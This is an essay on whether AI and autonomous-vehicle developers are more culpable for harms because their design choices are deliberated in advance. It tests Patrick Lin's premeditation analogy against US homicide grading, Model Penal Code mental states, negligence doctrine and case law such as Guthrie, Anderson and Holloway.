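# Advance deliberation and the culpability of AI developers

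## The claim that a programmed choice resembles a premeditated act

When a machine that makes its own decisions kills or injures someone, part of the explanation usually lies in a choice that people made long before, such as a rule they wrote, a number they set, a training goal they picked or a release date they settled on. These design-time choices are decisions about how a system will behave, made before it meets the situation in which someone is harmed. The people who make them are mostly developers, the companies or individuals that build and train the system, as distinct from the deployer who offers it and the user who operates it. On one view, which philosophers worked out for self-driving cars in the 2010s, having had time to think counts against the developer. People usually forgive a driver who panics because the driver had no chance to think, but the developer had months, so on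 this view a death that follows from the design starts to look like a planned killing.

Suppose a driver has stopped at a junction to let some children cross. The driver sees a pickup truck coming up fast from behind, panics and turns right to avoid it. The truck goes through the gap and kills two of the children. If the driver had stayed put, the likely result would have been a dented car and whiplash. Now suppose a self-driving car is in the same position. Its sensors detect the truck, and its software applies a rule that an engineer wrote a year earlier: if a rear-end collision is coming and the car can get out of the way safely, it should. The car turns right, and the truck kills the same two children.

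The philosopher Patrick Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, uses this crash to argue that the engineer is harder to forgive than the driver, even though the car and the driver did the same thing. He makes the general contrast with a simpler case, in which a driver startled by a small animal swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family. Prosecutors probably wouldn't charge that driver, because a forced, split-second reaction involves no forethought, malice or negligence. Lin writes that programmers and manufacturers don't have this "sanctuary of reasonable instincts". Because they face no urgent deadline, he argues, they have a responsibility to make better decisions than a driver reacting by reflex.

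So far this is a fairly modest claim that whoever has more time should be held to a higher standard. Lin goes further about the junction crash, arguing that either the programmer foresaw such deaths and wrote the software anyway, which someone could construe as "premeditated homicide", or she never saw the possibility, which is gross negligence. These two options are not exhaustive. A programmer might know that dodging a collision will occasionally endanger somebody else, judge that this will be rare, and keep the rule because it prevents many more injuries than it causes. She was aware of the danger, but it would be odd to say that she planned a killing.

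Lin makes the comparison more forcefully in his popular pieces. *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, which he wrote for *The Atlantic* in 2013 and the law professor Bryant Walker Smith reposted, still makes only the modest point that programmers have time to get it right and therefore bear more responsibility for bad outcomes. In a 2015 radio interview, *The Ethics Behind Driverless Cars*, Lin contrasts the human driver's "accidental accident" with the programmer's "deliberate accident". An animated video from the same year, which the Canadian legal magazine Slaw quotes in *Can a Self-Driving, Autonomous Car Really React in an Accident?*, says that an advance instruction "looks more like premeditated homicide". Stanford CIS's *Should a driverless car kill the kid or the retiree?* quotes him as writing that premeditation is "the difference between manslaughter and murder".

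That last remark is wrong as a statement of US federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Homicide* (2026) explains that malice separates murder from manslaughter, while premeditation separates first-degree from second-degree murder. The error matters because malice means, roughly, an intention to kill or an extreme disregard for human life, and planning does not by itself amount to either. Lin ends the 2016 chapter with a milder warning that manufacturers who ignore ethics could face a strong case for negligent design. The talk of homicide is probably best read as a comparison rather than a prediction of what prosecutors will charge.

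### The argument in five steps

Lin does not set the argument out formally. A fair reconstruction, with the conclusion as the last step, is:

1. Courts and legislatures treat premeditated harm as worse than the same harm done on impulse.
2. They do so because of the reflection that came before it.
3. Developers reflect without time pressure.
4. The harm carries out what the developers chose.
5. So the developers are more culpable than someone who did the same thing on the spot.

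"Culpable" here means deserving of fault, given one's state of mind and reasons.

The claim that the law treats planned harm as worse is well supported. A federal court can sentence a first-degree murderer only to death or life imprisonment, according to the Congressional Research Service, whereas second-degree murder carries any term of years up to life. Voluntary manslaughter, which covers intentional killing in the heat of passion, has a maximum of 15 years. But in their ordinary form, all of these grades distinguish among people who meant to kill, and the startled driver at the junction did not mean to kill anybody. The harsher punishment of planned killing is therefore less useful than it seems for comparing a planned rule with a panicked swerve.

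Why is planning worse? One court, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, reasoned that a person who meditates on a killing and then carries it out is more dangerous, more culpable or less capable of reform than one who kills on impulse. Only "more culpable" bears directly on what developers deserve; the other two are predictions about what the killer will do next. (Many writers also doubt that premeditation is a good measure of guilt in the first place.)

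Even if developers have time to deliberate, which seems the safest of the argument's premises, they may not use it. To convict someone of premeditated murder in a federal court, prosecutors must generally prove both that the defendant had the opportunity to deliberate on the act and that the defendant did so. An engineer who spent a year on collision avoidance without ever thinking of children on a crossing in front of the car had the opportunity to deliberate about that case but did not. That may well be a serious fault, but it is a fault of too little reflection, and the argument is supposed to condemn developers for reflecting.

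The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) reached part of Lin's conclusion without mentioning murder. It said that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably, and that courts judge this afterwards, taking the special circumstances into account. It thought that nobody could readily turn such judgments into general rules for programming a car in advance. It also held that accountability shifts from the motorist to other parties, including the manufacturers and operators of automated driving systems.

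This supports the idea that developers cannot claim the driver's excuse, which would concede that the act was wrong but deny or reduce their blame. It does not show that they are guiltier than the driver, because they may have a justification, meaning that the choice was right in the circumstances, and so need no excuse. The same commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

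### Four states of mind

Most crimes require proof of a particular state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. The most influential American classification is in the Model Penal Code, a template for legislatures that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 and that many states have adopted at least in part. UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* defines the four mental states in this classification. Three of the driving examples below come from the Supreme Court's decision in *Borden v. United States* (2021), as published by FindLaw.

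- **Purpose.** The person's conscious object is to cause the result. A driver steers straight at a neighbor he hates, wanting to hit him.
- **Knowledge.** The person is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not he wants it. A getaway driver sees a pedestrian in his path, would prefer a clear road, and keeps going.
- **Recklessness.** The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A driver goes through a neighborhood at 80 miles per hour and runs over a child whom he neither meant to hit nor was practically certain of hitting.
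- **Negligence.** The person should have been aware of such a risk and was not, and the failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. A driver travels for miles on an unlit road at night without noticing that the headlights are off, and hits a cyclist.

The list runs from most to least culpable, and proof of a higher state also satisfies a requirement for a lower one. None of the four definitions refers to how long the person thought. The getaway driver has perhaps a second to decide, but still ranks as more culpable than a speeding driver who planned the route all week.

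Months of design work do not by themselves make a developer more culpable, but they can change what the developer knows. A simulation or an early incident report can reveal a danger that nobody had noticed. If the developer then decides to accept that danger, the question shifts from negligence to recklessness. Recklessness also requires the risk to be both substantial and unjustifiable, so a programmer who keeps the dodging rule because it prevents far more injuries than it causes can at least argue that she was not reckless.

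The Code also complicates the driver's side of the comparison. It does not treat a reflex or convulsion as a voluntary act, and it requires a voluntary act, or a failure to do something one was able to do, for a crime. In his radio interview, Lin calls the human driver's response a reflex. If that is literally true, the driver escapes criminal guilt because the swerve was not a voluntary act, and the lack of time to reflect has little to do with it. Most real swerves presumably fall between reflex and deliberation, as choices made very quickly.

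### Culpability, liability and blame

In late 2019, Kevin George Aziz Riad's Tesla had its Autopilot driver-assist system on when it sped off a California freeway, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, and he pleaded not guilty. NYU Law's *In a Q&A, Mark Geistfeld examines the first criminal prosecution* reports that the victims' family sued both Riad and Tesla.

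In a criminal case, the state seeks punishment and must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. The Ninth Circuit's *16.1 Murder—First Degree (18 U.S.C. § 1111)*, a model instruction for federal juries, lists malice and premeditation among the elements of first-degree murder. In a civil case, the injured person or the family usually seeks money, and the standard of proof is lower. Often they need to show only carelessness, and under strict liability they don't need to show fault at all.

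Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it may or may not depend on culpability. A manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective part even if none of its staff did anything blameworthy. Blame is the judgment people actually make about who is at fault, which psychologists can measure with surveys and experiments. People may blame a company that no court would hold liable, and they may be wrong about what it deserves.

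The conclusion of the five-step argument concerns only culpability. Lin moves rather freely between the three (he says in the interview that the difference between an accidental and a deliberate accident is big "legally and ethically"), and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence about another. For example, a jury can award damages against a carmaker without finding that its engineers resemble murderers.

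### How closely a design choice fixes the harm

Whether a harm "carries out" what developers chose depends a lot on the kind of choice they made. The connection is closest when they wrote an explicit rule. An engineer can read the code and work out a year ahead that, given the sensor readings, the car at the junction will turn right. Even then, the rule determines the car's movement much more firmly than the deaths. The rule was to avoid trucks, and the children died because of where they happened to be standing.

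Cost weights specify a choice less directly than an explicit rule does. Many systems choose among actions with a cost function, which multiplies the badness of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results for each action. The system then picks the action with the lowest total. In an example from Lin, a car on a cliff road meets a school bus partly in its lane. If they collide, each of 30 people (28 children, the bus driver and the car's one occupant) dies with probability p. If the car drives off the cliff, its occupant is certain to die, but no one else does. When every life counts the same, the total is 30p for the collision and 1 for the cliff, so the system picks the cliff whenever p is above one in 30.

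If the developer gives the occupant's life a weight of w and everyone else's a weight of 1, the expected loss is 29p + wp for the collision and w for the cliff. At Lin's figure of p = 1/3, the car goes off the cliff if w is below 14.5 and hits the bus if w is above it. Who faces death therefore depends on w, which the developer may have set without ever thinking of a bus or a cliff, and on the car's own estimate of p, which nobody has until the moment arrives. Lin seems right that engineers cannot discover such weights by science and that people have to stipulate them. It is less clear that whoever chose w also chose the crash.

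The connection between a developer's choice and the resulting act is looser still when the developer sets a training objective. Developers of current AI models choose a network, a body of data and an objective, which is a way of scoring what the model does. A training procedure then adjusts a very large number of internal values, little by little, to improve the score. The model acquires tendencies that no one wrote line by line, and developers learn about many of them only by testing. A company that rewards a chatbot for answers that users rate highly has not chosen any particular answer, although it may have made flattering ones more likely.

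The abstract of a talk by Lin, in Santa Clara University's *Patrick Lin speaks at Tech Museum on May 13*, suggests that his argument covers learned behavior. It says that AI decisions are either scripted or the product of learning algorithms, and so they seem premeditated "in an important sense". Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives* suggests otherwise. It contrasts cars that teach themselves with cars whose ethics people program in advance, and it quotes Lin as saying that one involves forethought and the other does not (he may have been thinking of a human driver as "the other"). The claim that learned behavior is premeditated is hard to defend as it stands, because people who set a training objective deliberate about what to reward, which differs from deliberating about a death. The claim is stronger when testing has already shown the developer that the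 model tends toward a certain kind of harm and the developer goes ahead anyway.

Suppose a filter gives each request to a chatbot a risk score, and the chatbot declines any request that scores above a threshold set by the developer. Raising the threshold lets more dangerous requests through, while lowering it makes the chatbot refuse more harmless ones. The threshold therefore fixes the rate of each kind of error, and the developer can estimate both rates before launch. The developer can then know quite precisely how often the system will fail without knowing anything about the people those failures will affect.

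The release date has the least effect on how a system behaves, but it determines whether the public is exposed to the remaining faults. It is also an unusually clear human decision, often made in a meeting and approved with a signature. Lin's contrast covers this decision too, since in Stanford CIS's *Your Car May Be Programmed to Kill You* he objects to cars whose makers deliberately program them to target pedestrians "or put them at greater risk". Choosing a threshold or a release date is normally better described as putting people at greater risk than as targeting them. Of the Code's four states of mind, recklessness then fits best, provided that the risk was substantial and the developer had no good enough reason to take it.

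## Premeditation and the lost excuse of a sudden emergency

The five-step argument takes much of its force from the law of murder. It begins by claiming that courts and legislatures treat planned harm as worse than impulsive harm, and that they do so because of the reflection behind it. The first claim is roughly true of the many US states that grade murder by premeditation. The second is much weaker, and judges and scholars have attacked it since at least 1883. Neither claim has much bearing on people who never intended to kill anyone.

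### How premeditation became the test for the worst murders

No common-law jurisdiction divided murder into degrees until April 1794, when Pennsylvania's legislature did so to reserve the death penalty for the worst cases. The statute, which the law professor Michael Mannheimer sets out in *Not the Crime but the Cover-Up* (2011), defined first-degree murder as killing by poison or by lying in wait, any other wilful, deliberate and premeditated killing, and killing in the course of arson, rape, robbery or burglary. All other murder was second-degree. Virginia copied the scheme two years later, and by 1953 some version of it was in force in 37 states.

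The number has since fallen. Mannheimer counted 26 states that still used premeditation or deliberation to separate the two degrees of murder, along with the District of Columbia and the federal government. A year later, Kimberly Kessler Ferzan (2012) counted 29 in *Plotting Premeditation's Demise*, presumably because she included some statutes with unusual wording. In 17 of Mannheimer's states, only a first-degree murderer could face execution.

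Mannheimer illustrates what the test requires with an example from a treatise by Wayne LaFave, in which a killer has three thoughts, all about killing someone. He premeditates when he asks himself whether to kill the victim, and he forms the intent to kill when he answers yes. He deliberates when he then thinks something like "what about the consequences?" and decides to go ahead anyway.

Courts have found it very hard to distinguish premeditation from intent. Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of New York's highest court, complained that anyone who intends to kill has made a choice, so if choosing is enough for premeditation, every intentional killing is premeditated. States differ on the timing. By Ferzan's count, nine jurisdictions required an appreciable lapse of time between forming the plan to kill and carrying it out, ten states allowed premeditation to occur an instant before the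 act, and six allowed it to occur at the same moment. California's supreme court holds that the extent of the reflection matters more than its length.

This drift happened partly because judges did not like the results of a strict test. H2O's *Premeditation and Deliberation*, a note in an online casebook, suggests that when a killing was disturbing enough, courts weakened the requirement so that the killer would not be convicted of "only" second-degree murder.

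### A dishwasher and a cab driver

In February 1993, Dale Guthrie was washing dishes at a restaurant in Nitro, West Virginia, when a co-worker teased him and flicked him on the nose with a wet dishtowel. Guthrie took off his gloves, walked toward the man, pulled out a knife and stabbed him fatally in the neck. The trial judge told the jury that a murder is premeditated even if the intent to kill exists only for an instant, and that "willful, deliberate and premeditated" just meant intentional. The jury convicted Guthrie of first-degree murder.

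On appeal, Justice Cleckley (1995) wrote for the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals in *State of West Virginia v. Dale Edward Guthrie* that such instructions erase the difference between the two degrees. Prosecutors would now have to show some time between forming the intent to kill and killing, with an opportunity to reflect on that intent. The court declined to say how much time was needed. It had some doubt that Guthrie's was a first-degree case, but it held that a rational jury could find premeditation in the time he took to open his knife and use it. It reversed the conviction on other grounds. A concurring justice worried that the majority's language might suggest that an appreciable length of time must pass.

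Even a court that was trying to take premeditation seriously thought a few seconds might be enough. This is a problem for anyone who wants to base a charge against developers on how long they had to deliberate, because once a killer has reflected on his intent, further months of reflection do not put him in a worse legal category.

The best-known attempt to say what counts as evidence of reflection is *People v. Anderson* (1968). In 1962 Robert Anderson, a San Jose cab driver who had been drinking heavily, killed the ten-year-old daughter of the woman he lived with, inflicting more than 60 wounds. Two juries in turn convicted him of first-degree murder and chose the death penalty. California's supreme court reduced the second conviction to second-degree murder because, Justice Tobriner explained, brutality alone cannot show that a killer thought about the killing beforehand, and the prosecution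 had little other evidence that Anderson had.

The court sorted the evidence that had satisfied it in earlier cases into three kinds:

- Planning, meaning things the defendant did before the killing that were directed toward it.
- Motive, meaning a past relationship or dealings with the victim from which a jury could infer a reason to kill.
- Manner, meaning a killing so exact that the defendant must have followed a preconceived design.

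The court typically upheld first-degree convictions when all three kinds of evidence were present. Otherwise, it wanted either extremely strong evidence of planning, or evidence of motive together with one of the other two. Its example of strong planning was a man who parked near a girl's house, crept in, covered her head, cut cord to tie her hands, dragged her to an irrigation ditch and stabbed her in the chest with scissors. Later judges have used the categories more loosely. In 1992 Justice Panelli, writing for the same court, reversed a lower court that had reduced a first-degree conviction for lack of premeditation. Ferzan notes that the list is not exhaustive.

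Under these headings, the crash at the junction offers almost no evidence of a premeditated killing, however many documents a prosecutor could produce. The court defined planning as activity "directed toward, and explicable as intended to result in, the killing". The developer's files contain specifications, simulations and minutes of review meetings, but this year of work on collision avoidance is explicable as an effort to avoid collisions. As for motive, the engineer had never met the two children and had no reason to want them dead. She may have had a commercial reason to accept some risk to strangers, but that is not a motive to kill them. The car did turn in a precise and predictable manner, but it was turning to get clear of the truck.

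### Reflection without an intent to kill

The difficulty here is one of law rather than proof. Under every version of the test, premeditation aggravates an intent to kill that the defendant already has or forms by the end of his reflections. West Virginia's rule explicitly requires an opportunity to reflect on the intention to kill. Without that intent, a charge of premeditated murder fails, however long the person deliberated. An engineer can therefore spend a whole career deciding how cars should respond to trucks without meeting the requirements for this crime.

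Some writers point out that reflection can come before intent, as when a person coolly ponders whether to kill, decides to do it and acts at once. This does not help the argument against developers either, because the reflection is still about whether to kill.

Lin's claim that someone could construe the programmer's work as "premeditated homicide" depends on whether the programmer intended the deaths. Having time to deliberate cannot make up for a lack of intent. Whether a rule that selects who will be harmed can amount to such an intent is a separate, hard question.

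A person can commit murder without intending to kill. Ferzan notes that many jurisdictions treat a reckless killing as second-degree murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life, and some, such as Washington, treat it as first-degree. A developer who released a car knowing that it often failed to stop for pedestrians might conceivably face such a charge. But the prosecutor would argue from the size of the known risk and the weakness of the reasons for taking it. Months of meetings could help prove that the developer knew of the risk, though deliberation would not be an element of the crime.

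### Why the Model Penal Code dropped the test

The Model Penal Code does not divide murder into degrees. Its commentary, which Mannheimer quotes, attributes the courts' confusion to the lack of any intelligible policy behind the premeditation formula. The formula rests on the assumption that a person who plans a killing is worse than one who acts on sudden impulse. The drafters thought this was often false. A long internal struggle before a killing may reveal "the uncertainties of a tortured conscience", while a sudden killing may show depravity "so extreme that no hesitation is required".

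Both halves of this criticism have a standard example. The one for sudden killing comes from the English judge James Fitzjames Stephen, in an 1883 criticism of French law. A man out walking sees a boy sitting on a bridge above deep water and, purely out of cruelty, pushes him in. The boy drowns. The man had no plan, since a moment earlier he had not known the boy was there. Stephen thought the killing showed even more cruelty than many premeditated murders.

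The other example is a real case from North Carolina. On Christmas Eve 1985, John Forrest visited his terminally ill father in the hospital. Alone at the bedside, he wept, told his father how much he loved him, and shot him four times with a revolver he had to cock before each shot. He told the police he had promised not to let his father suffer. Justice Meyer (1987) wrote the opinion in *State v. Forrest* that upheld his conviction for first-degree murder and his mandatory life sentence. For premeditation, North Carolina required only that the killer had thought about the act beforehand "for some length of time, however short". Forrest normally carried the gun for his job as a truck driver, but he had brought it to the hospital on a day when he was not working. He also said he had thought about putting his father out of his misery.

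If reflection made killings worse, Forrest would be a worse killer than the man on the bridge, and hardly anyone believes that. Mannheimer notes that critics of the test nearly always cite this one case, which may mean that prosecutors rarely charge mercy killers with first-degree murder. But he accepts that prosecutors' good sense does not fix the test, because those killers are still guilty of first-degree murder as the law defines it.

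Ferzan thinks that people are culpable when their choices show insufficient concern for others, and that careful planning is one way to show it. A man who spends weeks working out how to kill his father has made the killing his project, and in her terms he identifies with it. But a man who kills without a second thought can show just as little concern, because he does not regard a human life as worth stopping to think about. A test of premeditation misses this second man. It also disregards motive, which is why it includes Forrest.

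This seriously weakens the claim about why the law punishes planners. Reflection can add to a person's guilt when it serves a bad end, but it may well count in their favor when they use it to pursue a good end or to work out whether an act is permissible.

### Six factors in a culpable choice

Ferzan argues that no single test could identify the worst killers, because at least six factors affect how culpable a choice is. Although she wrote about homicide, her factors are more useful than premeditation for judging a developer.

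She begins with the risks that a person imposes, as the person understands them, and considers all the dangers of death, injury and property damage together. For a developer, these risks depend on what the simulations, tests and incident reports had revealed by the time of the decision, and on how many people the system would reach, since a tiny risk on each trip can add up to a large one across a fleet.

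Culpability also depends on the person's reasons. Ferzan imagines a driver doing 100 miles per hour on a highway. He is culpable if he is trying to impress his friends, but perhaps not if he is rushing a critically injured friend to the hospital. Similarly, a developer who keeps a dodging rule because it prevents many more injuries than it causes differs from one who keeps it because rewriting the software would delay the launch, even if both deliberated for equally long. These reasons seem to me to matter most in the cases that people argue about, and a test of premeditation leaves them out.

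Ferzan's third factor is the person's attitude to the killing, which may be identification with it or utter indifference to it. Few developers identify with the deaths their products cause, and long planning is a sign of identification only if the plan aims at the harm. Developers are more likely to be accused of indifference. A team looks indifferent if it sees in the test logs that its car fails to detect pedestrians and never discusses the problem. Six weeks of arguing about those logs would normally be evidence of concern.

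The time available matters most directly through its effect on the quality of a person's reasoning. Anger, drink or mental illness can cut people off from the reasons against acting, and Ferzan would reduce their culpability accordingly. A developer working calmly over several months cannot claim that reduction. Ferzan would also increase punishment for people who reflected unusually well before a culpable killing, and for people who had the chance to do so and did not take it. This helps Lin, but it adds to the culpability of a choice that was already unjustified, and gives no reason to condemn someone who thought hard and took a justified risk.

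She and her co-author Larry Alexander also hold that negligence is not culpable, so it has no place in criminal law. On that view, an engineer who never thought of children on a crossing deserves no punishment for their deaths, no matter how many months she had. Lin would presumably reject this conclusion, and many people will find it too lenient.

The number of choices matters too. Someone who shoots, misses and shoots again has made two culpable choices. Ferzan adds that duration can substitute for number, so one movement with a ten-minute effect is equivalent to ten movements with one-minute effects. A single decision to release a system can create a risk that lasts for years. If the company then reads the incident reports and leaves the system unchanged, it has made another choice.

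The last factor is responsibility for earlier choices that impair one's later reasoning. Ferzan's examples are a man who gets drunk and a man who knows he is prone to violent rages and does nothing about it. Executives can do something similar by setting a schedule that leaves no time for testing, or by arranging reviews so that bad news never reaches the person who approves the release. The hurried engineer at the end of the process may then be less culpable, and the executives more culpable. For Ferzan, culpability is fixed when a person knowingly creates the risk. Two companies that release the same dangerous system for the same bad reasons are therefore equally culpable, even if only one of the systems kills anyone.

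### The deterrence defense

Mannheimer thinks the critics have judged the premeditation test by the wrong standard. Suppose two killers are equally culpable and dangerous, but one planned ahead. The planner is more likely to have worked out how to avoid or delay getting caught. Criminologists generally agree that the chance of punishment affects behavior at least as much as its severity, and that people discount distant punishments. So legislators have to threaten planners with harsher punishment to deter them as strongly as other killers.

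As a hypothetical example, if the police catch 80 percent of impulsive killers and 40 percent of planners, a 20-year sentence amounts to an expected 16 years for the impulsive killer and 8 for the planner. Legislators would have to double the planner's sentence to 40 years to make the expected punishments equal.

This argument is better than the more familiar one, that the threat of punishment deters planners but not impulsive killers. Mannheimer rejects that one because all intentional killers can be deterred to some extent. His own version also makes sense of the 1794 statute, whose drafters knew the deterrence theories of Cesare Beccaria and Montesquieu. The statute names poison and ambush, which help a killer escape detection. Ferzan replies that Mannheimer does not do the calculations needed to show that the benefits favor his position. She adds that anyone trying to prevent future harm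 might worry more about hot-tempered killers, who may be more dangerous to leave at large.

Even if Mannheimer is right, his defense does not help the case against developers. It justifies harsher punishment for planners without claiming that they are guiltier, but the five-step argument works only if they are. His defense also depends on the idea that planning makes a wrongdoer harder to catch. Software development tends to leave a trail of code, test results and emails, so a developer who deliberates in the ordinary way may be easier to investigate than a driver who speeds off. Mannheimer's reasoning does apply to a developer who hides bad test results, but because of the concealment rather than the deliberation.

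### The sudden emergency doctrine

The law of negligence has a much closer parallel to Lin's intuition that the panicked driver deserves more leniency than the programmer. Under the sudden emergency doctrine, a person who meets an unexpected danger that he did not carelessly create has to act only as a reasonable person might in that emergency. He can escape liability even if anyone with time to think could see that another choice would have been better.

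In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941), a New York City court excused a taxi driver who had acted in a sudden emergency. An armed robber fleeing his victim had jumped into the taxi and ordered him at gunpoint to drive. The driver set off, braked hard and leapt out while the cab was still moving. It rolled onto the sidewalk and injured a mother and her two small children. The court dismissed the family's lawsuit because it did not expect cool judgment from a man with a pistol pointed at him. A driver who abandoned a moving cab for no reason would almost certainly have lost.

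The emergency doctrine does not cover a danger that a person had reason to expect, and this limit matters a great deal for developers. In *Caristo v. Sanzone* (2001), a driver slid down an icy hill, past a stop sign and into another car. The trial judge instructed the jury on the doctrine, and the jury found for the driver. New York's highest court ordered a new trial because the driver had known that the weather was getting worse, so the ice was not a sudden surprise.

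The driver at Lin's junction could plausibly rely on the sudden emergency doctrine, since the truck came up fast and he had a second or so to react. The engineer could not, because she wrote her rule at a desk, under no such time pressure, to deal with trucks approaching from behind. For her, the truck was a foreseen hazard, like the ice on the hill.

But losing this leniency has modest consequences. After the court ruled against the driver in *Caristo*, he faced a new trial in which the jury would judge him by the ordinary standard of reasonable care, and he could still win. The ruling did not make him a premeditated wrongdoer, or even an especially bad driver. In a developer's case, the injured family must still show that the design work fell short of what a reasonable developer would have done, unless it sues under a rule that does not require fault.

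Lin's comparison may be persuasive because it shows a gap in culpability between the driver and the developer, and it is natural to conclude that deliberation made the developer more culpable. But the same gap would appear if her culpability were ordinary and the emergency had reduced the driver's. Deciding between these explanations requires comparing the developer with a third person who acted calmly and had a reasonable amount of time. Nothing in the junction example suggests that she is more culpable than that person.

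Ferzan illustrates the same structure with questions at academic conferences. People sometimes begin by saying that they haven't had time to give their question much thought, which reduces their responsibility if it turns out to be foolish. Someone who did have time lacks this excuse and bears ordinary rather than aggravated blame for a foolish question. Ferzan makes the related point that calm choice is the normal case in murder, and hot blood is the exception that calls for lesser punishment.

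### Whether more time raises the standard of care

*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), by the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, challenges the popular comparison between crash programming and the trolley problem, in which a bystander must decide at once whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one. Nyholm and Smids point out that the bystander is a single person facing an emergency as it happens, with only a few facts to consider. Deciding how cars should handle crashes is a kind of contingency planning, which groups of people do in advance. They are not under the same time pressure and can take into account as many considerations as they like, including who will be responsible afterwards.

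A group can also divide up the work, consult outsiders and check its members' mistakes, so it is reasonable to expect more from it than from one startled person. (Whether anybody in the group ends up answerable for the result is another matter.)

Nyholm and Smids also stress a difference that helps the developer. The trolley problem stipulates the outcomes, whereas people who program cars have to deal with risk and uncertainty. The driver at the junction might have been able to see the children. The engineer had a year to decide, but she couldn't see them because they were not there yet. Developers usually have more time but less information about the particular case, and a fair standard has to allow for both.

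Having more time does not raise the formal standard of care in negligence law, which remains reasonable care in the circumstances. An emergency is one of those circumstances, so some American courts have stopped giving juries a separate instruction about emergencies. In *Lyons v. Midnight Sun Transportation Services* (1996), Alaska's supreme court thought that the instruction added nothing useful to the ordinary standard. On this view, "excuse" is a slightly loose term for the taxi driver's defense, because he was not negligent in the first place.

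Having more time does change what the standard demands in practice, because it makes precautions less burdensome. Judge Learned Hand expressed the general idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The driver's burden in checking the crossing before turning is the risk that the truck hits him while he looks. The developer's equivalent check is a simulation. Suppose that it costs $50,000, that it has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise kill somebody, and that this loss is valued at $10 million. The expected benefit is $1 million, or 20 times the cost, so skipping the simulation would be negligent.

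Lin is right, in a sense, that a developer has a responsibility to make better decisions than a driver does. A developer can be at fault for failing to run a check that no driver could have run. But once a team has had enough time to do the work properly, another year does not make its eventual mistake more serious, unless that year brought new information or made another precaution practical.

Deliberation also has opposite effects in murder and negligence cases. A murder prosecutor uses evidence that the defendant thought carefully about the killing to make the defendant look worse. A negligence defendant will often want the jury to see how carefully the team thought about pedestrians, as evidence of reasonable care. Those records can hurt the defendant if they show that the team found a serious danger and ignored it, but then the complaint is about the failure to act, not the deliberation.

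Developers sometimes face emergencies too. A company might discover at two in the morning that its chatbot has started giving users dangerous medical advice, and the engineer on duty might have only a few minutes to decide whether to shut down a service that hospitals also rely on. If she makes the wrong call, she has a fair claim to the same leniency as the driver. Her employer may not, if it had months to prepare for such an emergency and never wrote a plan. A company also couldn't normally plead an emergency because it was rushing to meet a launch date it had set itself.

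## Intention and rules that choose in advance who is harmed

The engineer whose car dodged the truck did not intend to kill anyone. But suppose a carmaker's software contains a more explicit rule: "if a collision is unavoidable, steer into the vehicle in the next lane". Whoever wrote that rule specified months ahead that the car should hit another person, and so may seem to have had the intent that premeditated murder requires.

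There are two reasons to doubt that a developer who writes such a rule intends the harm. The rule applies only in a situation the developer hopes will never arise. And the developer may want the car to escape a worse crash without wanting to hurt the driver in the next lane, in which case the injury is a result of the rule but not the developer's aim.

### Intending harm only if it becomes necessary

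In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a carjacker who would rather not shoot anyone can still intend to do so. Holloway and an armed accomplice followed cars they wanted until the drivers parked. The accomplice then threatened to shoot unless the driver handed over the keys. The accomplice testified that they planned to steal the cars without hurting anybody, but that he would have used his gun on a driver who gave him a "hard time". The federal carjacking statute covered only people who acted "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm".

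The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens wrote that it was enough for the defendant to have intended, when demanding the car, to kill or seriously harm the driver if necessary, but that a bluff would not count. He relied on a 1912 Illinois case in which a union organizer pointed a gun at a worker and threatened to kill him unless he took off his overalls and quit work.

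Justice Scalia argued in dissent that nobody uses the word "intend" for something they hope they won't have to do. A man whose friend is seriously ill, for example, doesn't say that he intends to go to the friend's funeral next week. Scalia also worried that, under the majority's reading, someone who buys a little cocaine for himself and tells his wife that he could resell it if they ran short of money would be guilty of possessing it with intent to distribute.

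If the majority is right about intention in general, a developer's sincere hope that her rule never comes into play won't help her. But the court was interpreting one statute, and Stevens acknowledged that some state courts had ruled the other way. He also drew from the earlier cases the principle that a defendant cannot escape a finding of intent by making the victim comply with a condition that the defendant has no right to impose. Unlike the robber, the developer imposes no condition on anyone, and she is trying to prevent the crash she is planning for.

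The Model Penal Code has a more general rule, which Stevens quoted. A conditional purpose counts as a purpose unless the condition "negatives the harm or evil" that the law is meant to prevent. For example, a man who picks up an umbrella, meaning to keep it only if it is his own, has no purpose to steal. A woman who keeps a gun by her bed and intends to shoot an attacker only if nothing else will save her life has a conditional intent to kill, but presumably not one that the law of murder is meant to prevent. Whether "if X happens, hit Y" counts against a developer therefore depends partly on whether hitting Y would be permissible once X had happened.

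A written rule is in one way a firmer commitment than the carjacker's. He might lose his nerve when the driver refuses, but the car's software will do what the rule specifies unless somebody changes it first. In *Mens Rea and Inchoate Crimes*, Alexander and Kessler (1997; Kessler later published as Ferzan) discuss offenses such as attempt, which the law punishes before any harm occurs. They note that the law accepts a purpose as sufficient even if some circumstances would lead the person to give it up, since people can renounce these crimes. The rule's firmness shows how settled the developer's plan is, but not what she plans to bring about.

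### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Philosophers commonly distinguish harm that a person uses as a means from harm that is a side effect. The standard illustration compares two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a bystander saves five people by diverting a trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. The bystander does not need that death and would prefer the side track to be empty. In the second, someone saves the five by pushing a large man in front of the trolley, and so needs him to be there. Many people think the second act is much worse, even though one person dies and five survive in both cases. The Model Penal Code's category of purpose covers means as well as ends. Harm that someone foresees but does not aim at may still be criminal, but it falls under a different category of culpability.

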